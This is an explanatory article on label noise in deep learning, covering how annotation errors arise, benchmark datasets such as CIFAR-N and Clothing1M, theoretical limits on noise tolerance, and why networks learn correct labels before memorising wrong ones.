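# Noisy labels in deep learning: finding and correcting label errors where a model disagrees with its training labels

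## Label noise, and what it means for a model to disagree with a label

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in a classifier's training data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and it learns from labeled examples. People or programs assign the labels, often cheaply and in bulk, and get some of them wrong. Suppose a collection of animal photographs includes a picture of a dog labeled "fox". A neural network trains on the whole collection, including that picture, and then gives "dog" as the most probable class for it. The network's output differs from the label, and in this case the output is right.

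Engineers use disagreements between a model and its training labels to find wrong labels without looking at every example. MIT's lecture *Label Errors and Confident Learning* uses a hypothetical dataset of dogs, foxes and cows, in which a model assigns a high probability of "dog" to 100 images labelled dog, 56 labelled fox and 32 labelled cow. Anyone cleaning this dataset wants to know how many of those 88 images labelled fox or cow really show dogs, and whether to change their labels. The answers depend on how the labelling errors arose and how the model arrived at its predictions.

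### From image to prediction

For each input, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the scores for the dog photograph are 2.2 for dog, 1.0 for fox and 0.3 for cow, an example taken from the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, with the class names changed. The exponentials are 9.03, 2.72 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1, so the probabilities are 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The class with the highest probability, here dog, is the argmax prediction. A disagreement occurs when the argmax prediction differs from the label in the dataset. The probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, here 0.21 for fox, is called self-confidence.

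Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the recorded label. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the recorded class. For this photograph, the loss is about 1.6 if the recorded label is "fox" and would be 0.37 if it were "dog". The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class. With the label "fox", the derivatives are 0.69 for dog, −0.79 for fox and 0.10 for cow. A training step moves each score against its derivative, so it raises the fox score and lowers the other two, the dog score more than the cow score.

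This calculation doesn't use the true class. Each time the network trains on the photograph, the update pushes its prediction towards "fox". The network predicts "dog" only if the updates from other photographs outweigh this push, as they often do early in training.

### Given label, true label, best label

The given label is the one recorded in the dataset, which may be wrong. The true label is the class the example really belongs to. The best label is the most probable true class given the input, which is what an ideal classifier would predict. The true label and the best label are the same for a sharp photograph of a dog, but they can differ when the image is ambiguous.

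Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the model outputs exactly those probabilities, so the ideal classifier's argmax prediction is "shirt". About 40 of every 100 such photos show T-shirts, so the ideal classifier would disagree with about 40 of the labels even if all 100 were correct.

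Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*, formalize this distinction for two classes. They write η(x) for the probability that an example with input x belongs to class 1. The true label is a random draw from that probability. The best label, which they call the "correct label", is class 1 if η(x) exceeds one half and class 0 otherwise, so it depends only on the input. Their correction method tries to recover the best label. A method that uses only the image can hardly do otherwise, but if it worked perfectly it would relabel the 40 T-shirts as shirts.

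Ordinary benchmarks contain such images. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgments, about 51 per image, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show one of these images that people variously labeled cat, dog and bird. They argue that this kind of disagreement is part of the task, not a mistake to correct. Someone could still identify the blurry garment by checking the stockroom. But whether one sentence implies another, which is also among their cases, may have no answer beyond how competent readers vote. There, "true label" means little more than the label a randomly chosen reader would give.

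### How labels go wrong

The noise rate is the share of examples whose given label differs from the true label. It doesn't show which mistakes occur. A transition matrix does, by listing the probability of each given label for each true class. The matrix for the dogs, foxes and cows might look like this, with invented figures.

| True label | Given "dog" | Given "fox" | Given "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
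| Dog | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fox | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Cow | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

With equal numbers of each animal the noise rate is about 13%, nearly all of it confusion between dogs and foxes.

In symmetric noise, the simplest pattern, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, every diagonal entry of the matrix is 0.6 and every other entry is 0.4/9, or about 0.044. Accidental mistakes come closest to this pattern in practice. Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, list accidental clicks among the common sources of wrong labels, though they think symmetric noise is unlikely to describe a realistic dataset. They also warn that published results may not be comparable, because some experimenters draw the random label from all the classes, including the true one. A nominal noise rate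 of 40% on ten classes then changes only 36% of the labels.

Class-dependent noise, which many papers call asymmetric noise, varies with the true class but not with the individual example, as in the table above. It arises when annotators confuse similar classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label small photographs and found that about 20% of snake and worm images were labelled as the other class, with a similar rate of confusion between foxes and wolves.

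Under feature-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the example itself, so each image effectively has its own transition matrix. This noise arises when some feature misleads one annotator after another. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) lower the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur, snout and ears fade, leaving a silhouette that could pass for a black cat. Most people would label a sharp picture of the same dog correctly. In *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) noticed a similar pattern on shopping sites, where the hoodies that sellers listed as "windbreaker" or "jacket" tended to look alike.

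Human label errors seem to depend on the image as well as its true class. Wei and colleagues divided the images of each true class into five groups of similar images and counted the labels that workers had given in each group. If the noise depended on class alone, the groups within a class would show the same pattern apart from chance. The patterns differed, and a comparison with artificial class-dependent noise that had the same average transition matrix gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. A network trained in the ordinary way on their noisiest set of human labels also scored 9 percentage points lower on the test images than one trained on the artificial version. The gap was smaller for most methods designed to resist noise, and one of them did slightly better on the human labels.

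When annotators' mistakes follow a visible feature of the input, a network can learn to make the same mistakes. Its predictions may then agree with the wrong labels.

### The datasets on which researchers test

To evaluate a method for handling wrong labels, researchers need data whose correct labels they know. Most often, they take an existing dataset, treat its labels as correct, change a chosen share of the training labels, and measure accuracy on the unaltered test set. One such dataset, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, so it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026), for example, injects symmetric noise at 20%, 50% and 80%, and both class-dependent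 and feature-dependent noise at 40%. A common recipe for class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10 relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses.

The original labels also contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check suspicious cases and confirmed 54 errors in the CIFAR-10 test set and 585 in the CIFAR-100 test set, out of 10,000 labels each.

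Wei and colleagues built CIFAR-N by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and the researchers made several label sets from their answers. One worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image, picking a broad group first and then a class within it.

| Dataset | Source of the given label | Noise rate |
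|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, injected noise | Artificial flips of the original label | Chosen by the experimenter |
| CIFAR-10N, "aggregate" | Majority vote of three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, "random" (three sets) | One worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | A wrong answer, if any of the three was wrong | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N | One worker's answer | 40.20% |
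| Clothing1M | Keywords in the seller's text | About 38% |

The "worst" set is a stress test, with a noise rate more than twice that of a single worker. Since 40.21% of images received at least one wrong label, all three workers were right on 59.79%, but they were unanimous on 60.27%. The difference is roughly 240 images on which all three picked the same wrong class, where "wrong" means different from the official label. Either one feature misled all three workers or the official label is the mistake. On CIFAR-100N, some of the errors are a matter of convention. For example, a photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to label it "man".

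Xiao and colleagues built Clothing1M by gathering a million product photos from shopping websites and sorting them into 14 types of garment. A program assigned a label when the seller's text contained the keywords of exactly one type. The researchers then corrected 72,409 labels by hand and found by comparison that 61.54% of the automatic labels were right. The errors are very uneven. Of the true sweaters, 62% were labeled "knitwear" and only 26% "sweater", so the most common label for that class is wrong. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a hypothesis test indicating that the noise in Clothing1M depends on the image, as it does in CIFAR-N.

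These collections are still the standard ones. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) has results on all of them and on WebVision, a set of about 2.4 million images from the web.

### Which side erred

The label can be right or wrong and so can the model, which makes four combinations.

| | Model predicts the true label | Model predicts another class |
|---|---|---|
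| Given label is right | Agreement, and nothing to fix | Disagreement. The model erred, and adopting its prediction would spoil a good label |
| Given label is wrong | Disagreement. The label erred, and adopting the prediction would repair it | Agreement if both have the same wrong class, so the error stays hidden. Disagreement if they have different wrong classes, and adopting the prediction swaps one error for another |

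Someone looking at the data can see whether the model and the label agree, but not which row or column of the table an example falls in. Three of the outcomes in the table appear as disagreement, and the model's prediction should replace the label in only one of them. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as how often the model errs on each class.

To measure how often each case occurs, Northcutt and colleagues flagged suspect labels with a method that allows for how confident the model usually is on each class, which makes it a more careful filter than plain disagreement. Five workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. On CIFAR-10 the method flagged 275 test images. At least three workers upheld the given label on 221 of them, and a majority preferred the model's label on only 18. The method did better on ImageNet, a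 much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the given label did not get a majority on 2,916 of 5,440 flagged images. Of those 2,916, a majority chose the model's label on just 1,428, both labels on 597 and neither on 293. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

Hidden errors are harder to count because nobody has a reason to look at them. They can be counted in CIFAR-100N because its true labels are available. Fan and Li examined the training images whose given labels a standard cleaning method had scored as most likely to be right. On these images, the model's prediction matched the given label 99.7% of the time and the true label 74.7% of the time. So for about one image in four, the given label was wrong and the model predicted the same wrong label. A search for disagreements would have missed these errors.

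## Why a model trained on wrong labels can still predict the right class

A network trained on a dog photograph labelled "fox" can still predict "dog" for it, because most similar photographs are labelled "dog". The share of wrong labels a model can tolerate depends heavily on the pattern of the errors. Some models stay above 90% accuracy when four fifths of their training labels are wrong, while others lose accuracy when only a tenth are.

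### The probabilities that a model learns

Every input has two sets of probabilities. The clean posterior is the probability of each true class given the input, and the noisy posterior is the probability of each given label. For the blurry garment described earlier, the clean posterior is 60% shirt and 40% T-shirt. The noisy posterior also depends on the mistakes that annotators make. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, link the two with a sum over the true classes i:

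P(given label is k | x) = Σᵢ P(given label is k | true class is i, x) × P(true class is i | x)

The first factor on the right is the entry in row i and column k of the transition matrix. (Some papers, such as *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), swap the rows and columns.) The probability that a photograph has the label "fox" is the sum of three terms, one each for dogs, foxes and cows. The dog term is the probability that the photograph shows a dog multiplied by the rate at which annotators label dogs as foxes, and the other two are calculated the same way.

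Cross-entropy training pushes the model's outputs towards the label frequencies, so with unlimited data and enough flexibility, a model trained on the given labels learns the noisy posterior. Those probabilities can be far from the clean ones. But the model predicts the class with the highest probability, so it still predicts the best label wherever the same class is most probable in both posteriors.

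Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call noise "class-preserving" if the correct class is still the most likely label for every input. Their counterexample is a dataset in which annotators label wolves "dog" more often than "wolf". A model trained perfectly on it would classify wolves as dogs, and more data labelled in the same way wouldn't help. Something similar probably happens with the sweaters in Clothing1M, most of which are labelled "knitwear".

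### Symmetric noise

Symmetric noise treats all the wrong classes alike, so the sum simplifies. With K classes and a noise rate of r, Oyen and colleagues get

noisy probability = (1 − rK/(K−1)) × clean probability + r/(K−1)

With ten classes and a noise rate of 60%, the multiplier is one third and the added constant is 0.067. For an image that certainly shows a dog, the probability of "dog" falls from 1 to 0.40, and each of the other nine classes gets 0.067. The model is only 40% confident in the right answer, but that is still six times its confidence in any other class. For the blurry garment, the probability of "shirt" falls from 0.60 to 0.267 and that of "T-shirt" from 0.40 to 0.200. The order of the classes can't change while the multiplier is positive, because every probability is multiplied by the same number and increased by the same constant.

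*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same noise as replacing some of the labels with random draws from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a noise rate of 60% amounts to replacing two thirds of the labels, since a tenth of the random draws land on the true class by chance. The random labels favour no class, so the untouched third makes the true class the most common label.

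The multiplier reaches zero when the noise rate is (K−1)/K, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Toner and Storkey quote Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who restricted their 1988 analysis of the two-class case to noise rates below one half because at one half the errors "destroy all possible information" about the true class.

In experiments, accuracy drops suddenly close to these limits. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes, with increasing shares of the labels changed at random. Average accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 99.0% with no noise, 98.0% with half the labels wrong and 84.9% with 85% wrong. With 90% wrong, it was 9.1%, about the same as guessing. With 95% wrong, it was 0.1%, far worse than guessing, because the true class had become the rarest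 label for each digit and the network had learned not to predict it.

Even when the noise rate is below the theoretical limit, noise makes learning harder because it shrinks the gap between the top class and its rivals, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. Zhu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to 400 points from two overlapping clusters, with 45% of the labels wrong. That much noise shrinks the gap between the two classes to a tenth of its original size. Accuracy across five runs ranged from 60% to 93%, depending on the random draw, even though the noise rate was five points below the limit.

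A model that has learned the right classes under heavy noise will disagree with a great many labels. Toner and Storkey show that under symmetric noise, the error rate measured against the given labels is

error against given labels = (1 − rK/(K−1)) × error against true labels + r

With ten classes and 60% noise, a perfect classifier disagrees with 60% of the given labels on new data, and a classifier that gets 30% of the true labels wrong disagrees with 70%. So a high rate of disagreement doesn't show that a model is bad, and it doesn't reveal the model's true accuracy unless the noise rate is known. But of two models, the one that agrees more often with noisy labels on new data is also more accurate on the true labels, apart from chance variation.

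### Errors that favour one class

Real annotators mix up particular classes, which lowers the limit. Suppose an image certainly shows a dog and all the wrong labels for dogs are "fox". At a noise rate of r, the image gets the label "dog" with probability 1−r and "fox" with probability r, so "fox" becomes the more likely label once r passes 50%, however many classes the dataset has. If the errors fall evenly on s other classes, the limit is s/(s+1), which is 67% for two wrong classes and 83% for five.

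Oyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four methods designed to cope with label noise. When all the mislabeled examples in a class got the same wrong label, the accuracy of all four methods dropped sharply between 40% and 60% noise. CleanLab, which removes suspect examples before training, was the most accurate at 40% noise, but its accuracy fell from 83% there to 22% at 60%. When the errors were spread across five wrong classes, its accuracy fell only from 87% to 82% over the same range.

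These limits apply to images whose true class is certain. Ambiguous images can go wrong much sooner. Suppose annotators label dogs and foxes at these rates:

| True label | Given "dog" | Given "fox" | Given "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fox | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In both rows the right label is the most common one, and the noise rates of 40% and 30% are below the 50% limit. Now take an image that is 52% likely to show a dog and 48% likely to show a fox. Its noisy probabilities are

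- dog: 0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.408
- fox: 0.52 × 0.3 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.492
- cow: 0.52 × 0.1 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.100

The model predicts "fox" when the best label is "dog" because annotators call dogs foxes more often than they call foxes dogs, which biases every close call towards "fox". Setting the first two sums equal shows that the model predicts "dog" only when the clean probability of a dog is above 62.5%, so it gets every image between 50% and 62.5% wrong. The number of errors depends on how many images lie in that range, and a dataset of sharp photographs might have almost none.

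If the rate at which each class is mislabeled is known, the resulting bias in a model's predictions can be corrected. For two classes, *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) subtracts from each class's predicted probability the rate at which the other class wrongly receives its label, then picks the class with the larger result. Novello and Tonello tested this on a small breast-cancer dataset after changing 10% of one class's labels and 30% of the other's. Without correction, noise like this leads a model to predict the first class when its true probability is above 33%, instead of 50%. The correction raised accuracy from 92.1% to 95.6%, compared with 98.2% when the labels had no noise.

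In practice the table is unknown, and estimating it from the noisy labels alone requires assumptions. For example, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* assumes that the noise depends only on the true class and that each label is more common among examples of its own class than among examples of any other class.

### What the proofs guarantee

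Researchers call a training loss noise-tolerant if the best possible classifier under that loss is equally accurate whether it learns from clean or noisy labels. Much of the work on this property concerns symmetric losses, which add up to the same total over all possible labels, whatever the prediction. This use of "symmetric" is unrelated to symmetric noise.

The condition helps because of how symmetric noise enters the average loss. An example keeps its true label with probability 1−r and gets each of the K−1 wrong labels with probability r/(K−1). If the losses over all K labels add up to a constant C, its expected loss is

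(1 − rK/(K−1)) × loss on the true label + C × r/(K−1)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so minimising the noisy loss is the same as minimising the clean loss as long as the noise rate is below (K−1)/K.

Novello and Tonello prove that cross-entropy tolerates symmetric noise up to the same limit of (K−1)/K even though, unlike mean absolute error, it isn't a symmetric loss. Symmetry is enough for noise tolerance but isn't necessary. Several papers had wrongly concluded from the lack of symmetry that cross-entropy isn't noise-tolerant, and this became a common reason to replace it. A model trained with cross-entropy learns different probabilities from noisy labels than from clean ones, but the same class has the highest probability, as in the example with 0.40 and 0.067.

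Proofs for other kinds of noise need stronger conditions. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) puts the limit at 50% for class-dependent noise. Its proof for feature-dependent noise assumes that some classifier reaches zero loss on the clean data, which rules out ambiguous images like the one above. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) loosens the symmetry condition, because symmetric losses are hard to train with, and derives a bound on the extra error for each type of noise.

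These results all describe the best classifier under a given loss, but a real network trained on a finite dataset may not reach it. In Novello and Tonello's experiments, a standard 34-layer network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 reached 86% accuracy with 20% symmetric noise, 76% with 60% and 59% with 80%. In theory, the best classifier loses no accuracy at these noise rates. Most of the gap probably comes from memorisation, in which a network trained for long enough fits individual wrong labels.

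### Errors that depend on the image

Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 50 black foxes, and annotators label 40 of them "dog" and everything else correctly. The noise rate is only 0.4%, but among black foxes the label "dog" is four times as common as "fox", so a model that treats them as a distinct group learns to predict "dog" for all of them. It then agrees with the 40 wrong labels and disagrees with the ten right ones. Changing the labels to match its predictions would make all 50 wrong. A real network might still classify black foxes correctly if it relied on head shape, which they share with the correctly labelled red foxes, but the training labels don't show that head shape is the right feature to use.

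The overall noise rate is therefore a poor guide when errors cluster, because the effect depends on the noise at each input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. For two classes, it requires the two rates of mislabelling to add up to less than 1 at every input, so that the given label always carries some information about the true one. This condition is weaker than being class-preserving. The breast-cancer labels above meet it, with rates that add up to 0.4, but their noise still moved the decision boundary.

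Oyen and colleagues argue that label errors do more harm on clear examples than on ambiguous ones. Near the boundary between two classes, even an ideal classifier is often wrong, so a shift in the boundary does little harm. Label errors on clear examples, far from the boundary, can create a new boundary where none existed.

The experiments testing this used artificial data, points in a plane from up to ten partly overlapping clusters, with 100 training points per class and a small neural network. In one version, the points closest to a boundary were the most likely to have a wrong label. In another, the points farthest from a boundary were the most likely to be mislabeled, and the wrong label was always the most plausible alternative. This second pattern significantly lowered accuracy at noise rates of only 10% and 20%, where symmetric noise had almost no effect. A further version gave every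 point the same chance of a wrong label, and only the choice of wrong class depended on the point. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those for class-dependent noise, so the harm came mainly from which points were mislabeled.

To overturn the prediction for a clear example, slightly more than half the labels of similar examples must be wrong in the same way. A 10% noise rate is therefore enough to overturn the predictions for up to roughly 20% of inputs. A model that follows the labels could then reach at most about 80% accuracy, while the same amount of symmetric noise would not reduce an ideal classifier's accuracy. An adversary could introduce such errors on purpose. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) includes an example in which an attacker produces an extremely poor classifier by corrupting a fairly modest share of the data.

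The artificial data show the worst that clustered errors can do. Accidental errors are unlikely to cluster so harmfully, and Oyen and colleagues' results on photographs suggest that errors based on general resemblance do much less damage. They generated feature-dependent noise for CIFAR-10 by giving images the labels of classes they resembled, using a fixed formula for visual similarity. At a noise rate of 20%, each of the four methods was within two percentage points of its accuracy under class-dependent noise. At 40%, the differences were larger but went in both directions. When the noise depended on the image, one method's accuracy fell from 86% to 78%, and another's rose from 57% to 75%.

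### How much signal survives

Zhu and colleagues developed a measure that covers all of these cases. For each input, they take the class with the highest noisy probability and find its lead over a rival class. They divide this by the lead that the top class has over the same rival in the clean posterior. The smallest such ratio over all the rivals is the relative signal strength:

relative signal strength = minⱼ (highest noisy probability − noisy probability of j) / (highest clean probability − clean probability of j)

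In the paper's first example, the clean posterior for three classes is (0, 1, 0) and the noisy posterior is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The second class leads in both, but its smallest lead shrinks from 1 to 0.3, so the signal strength is 0.3. In the second example, the noisy posterior is (0, 0, 1), which ranks the wrong class first. The third class's lead over itself is zero, so the signal strength is zero. Signal strength is zero whenever the noise changes which class comes first, as it does for the 52% dog. Under symmetric noise, it equals the earlier multiplier, so it is one third for every image at 60% noise on ten classes.

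A third example shows why strength isn't defined by an ordinary measure of distance between probabilities, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the clean posterior is (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) and the noisy posterior is either (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) or (0.10, 0.60, 0.30). The second noisy posterior is much closer to the clean one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But it cuts the top class's lead over the second most likely class from 0.45 to 0.30, which gives a strength of 0.67, against 0.69 for the first. The first is therefore slightly more useful for picking the top class, even though it swaps the probabilities of the other two classes.

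The measure leads to a limit on what any learning method can do. Consider all the problems in which the signal strength exceeds some value κ on all but a share ε of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any method that sees only the noisy data, some problem of this kind makes its error rate exceed the ideal classifier's by at least

(K−1)/K × ε + a term of the order of 1/(κ√n)

where n is the number of training examples. The first part never goes away. Their proof imagines a group of inputs, a share ε of the total, that all have the same given label, while their true class could be any of the K. The data look identical in every case, so a learner can only guess and is right one time in K. The second part shrinks with more data, but more slowly when the signal is weak. With a strength of one third, it takes nine times as many examples to get it down to the same size.

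They then show that a simple method, which ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the given labels, comes close to this limit. Its excess error is at most ε plus a term that also shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√n), up to logarithmic factors. This term is larger when the method chooses from a more flexible set of classifiers. The proof assumes that the set includes the best possible classifier for the noisy labels.

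This is a strong argument for ignoring noise, but it concerns the worst case over all noise patterns. The 52% dog counts as an input with no signal, yet a learner that knew the transition matrix would classify it correctly. Knowing that the noise depends only on the true class can also be enough, because the matrix can then be estimated. A few hundred trusted labels would help too. The theorem rules out a method that does substantially better on every noise pattern without any such knowledge, but methods that use it could still do better.

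Zhu and colleagues also worked out when the noise can't change the top class for any input. If each input's true class is certain, this holds exactly when the correct label is the most common one at every input. If inputs can be ambiguous to any degree, only symmetric noise is safe, though its rate may vary from one input to another. Noise that produces some wrong labels more often than others will change the top class for some input whose leading classes are close enough in probability, as it did with the dogs and foxes.

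### Ignoring the noise in practice

An ordinary deep network is poorly suited to this approach because it is flexible enough to fit the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues instead pass the images through a network that someone has already trained without the noisy labels, and record its internal features, the list of numbers it computes for each image. They then fit a linear classifier to these features and the given labels, without correcting for noise. A linear classifier has little capacity to memorise individual images.

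The best features tested came from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images without labels. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, a linear classifier on these features was 99.3% accurate with no noise, 99.0% with 60% of labels wrong and 95.5% with 80% wrong. At 90%, the predicted limit, its accuracy fell to 10.1%. A linear classifier on the raw pixels also lost little accuracy at 60% noise, falling from 41% to 37%, but its accuracy was low even without noise.

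The table compares test accuracy, in per cent, on the human labels of CIFAR-N. ProMix, which selects examples that are probably clean as it trains, was among the leading methods when Zhu and colleagues published.

| Method | CIFAR-10N "aggregate" | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.65 | 96.34 | 73.79 |
| Linear classifier, features from a network trained on ImageNet | 89.18 | 85.32 | 62.89 |
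| Linear classifier, features learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels | 91.78 | 87.84 | 57.95 |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 98.69 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| Same, with a sigmoid loss in place of cross-entropy | 98.86 | 96.66 | 82.03 |
| ProMix with one of Novello and Tonello's losses | 97.69 | 96.38 | 73.93 |

Ignoring the noise gave accuracy more than nine points higher on CIFAR-100N and slightly lower on the "worst" labels. The advantage depends on DINOv2, since the same recipe with weaker features did far worse than ProMix. Noise still lowers the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is 92.85% with clean labels and nearly ten points less with the human labels. On these features, the symmetric sigmoid loss was about a point better than cross-entropy on the "worst" labels and about a point worse on CIFAR-100N.

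Since then, Novello and Tonello have beaten the original 95.71% on the "worst" labels with their version of ProMix, but not the sigmoid loss's 96.66%. On CIFAR-100N they are still far behind. *XMix* (2026), which also builds on ProMix, outperforms every method it is compared with on both datasets, with the clearest gains at higher noise rates.

Ignoring the noise works well even on the "worst" labels, 40% of which are wrong. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, and used each to estimate the probability of each class given the image. They estimated that the most probable class differs between the two for at most 4% of the images. This is consistent with the 3.5-point drop in accuracy from training on the noisy labels instead of the clean ones. People often mislabel these images, but for most images no single wrong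 label is more common than the right one.

The method also worked well when the noise depended on the image. With synthetic feature-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features was 98.2% accurate at a noise rate of 30% and 93.4% at 40%, falling to 74.7% at 50%. A method designed to estimate this kind of noise scored 72.3%, 58.6% and 54.0% at the same noise rates, but it didn't use those features.

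Good features may not be enough when a class is rare. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests of small classifiers on features from DINOv2 and other pretrained networks. One of the datasets has 25,331 images of eight kinds of skin lesion, and only 239 show the rarest, dermatofibroma. If 20% symmetric noise were applied to the whole dataset, about 190 of these would keep their label, while roughly 720 images of other conditions would be mislabelled as dermatofibroma. Four out of five images with that label would then show something else. In theory, a model trained on enough data will still predict the right class, but 190 images may not be enough.

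Excellent features can lose their advantage if the network that produces them is also trained on the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on a smaller version of DINOv2, then trained the whole network. The second step raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean CIFAR-10 labels, but cut it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the noisy "worst" labels.

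## Getting predictions that have not memorised the labels

A network that trains for long enough fits almost every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, so few disagreements remain to inspect. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on noisy CIFAR labels with ordinary cross-entropy for 40 epochs (passes through the training data). They then counted how many of 5,000 training images had a prediction that differed from the given label.

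| Labels | Wrong labels (%) | Disagreement after 2 epochs (%) | Disagreement after 40 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, "aggregate" | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 16.5 | 17.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 58.4 | 61.0 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3 | 42.0 | 0.0 |

After two epochs, the disagreement rate is close to the noise rate. After 40 epochs, the model disagrees with so few labels that a dataset with 40% wrong labels would look clean. Even the early rate can mislead, because wrong labels the model agrees with and correct labels it disagrees with can cancel out in the total.

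The two main remedies are to take predictions before the network memorises the labels, or to take each example's prediction from a network that did not train on it.

### Predicting early

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard deep networks can fit a training set even when its labels are random. The same year, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that their networks first learned simple patterns that many examples share, and only later fitted the wrong labels that contradict those patterns. An example whose loss is small early in training is therefore probably labelled correctly. *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits Arpit's finding as the origin of many cleaning methods.

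Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At each epoch, they recorded whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong given label or some other class for each mislabelled image. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of these images, but later it predicted the given label instead. Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 20% noise in *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*, and their network had memorised almost all the mislabelled images by epoch 50. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 99–100% of the mislabelled images were memorised by the end of training.

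A network can match a few wrong labels without memorising anything. If it is 90% accurate on ten classes and spreads its mistakes evenly, it predicts any particular wrong class about 1.1% of the time, so it will match about 1.1% of symmetric label errors by chance. If the annotators' errors all turn deer into horses and the network also mistakes 10% of deer for horses, it will match the wrong label on 10% of the mislabelled deer. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, calculate this chance level. They use the uncorrected share of matches to estimate when memorisation happens, and also give estimates corrected for chance.

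### Why the correct labels win at first

Each example pushes on the network with a strength equal to the gap between the predicted probability and the target. Suppose a network is learning to tell dogs from foxes using 100 photographs, 80 of them correctly labelled. At the start it gives every photograph a probability of about 0.5 for each class, so each pushes with strength 0.5. On the features that dogs share and foxes lack, 80 photographs push the right way and 20 the wrong way. The net push is 60 × 0.5 = 30 in the right direction, so the network learns to recognise dogs, including those labelled "fox".

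As the network learns, the gradients from the correctly labelled photographs shrink. Once it gives each photograph's true class a probability of 0.8, the 80 correctly labelled photographs contribute a total gradient of 80 × 0.2 = 16 to the true class's logit, and the 20 mislabelled ones contribute 20 × 0.8 = 16 in the opposite direction. These cancel, so the network can lower the loss further only by using details peculiar to individual photographs, not the features they share. Each mislabelled photograph's gradient is now four times as large as each correctly labelled one's, so the network starts to memorise the mislabelled photographs.

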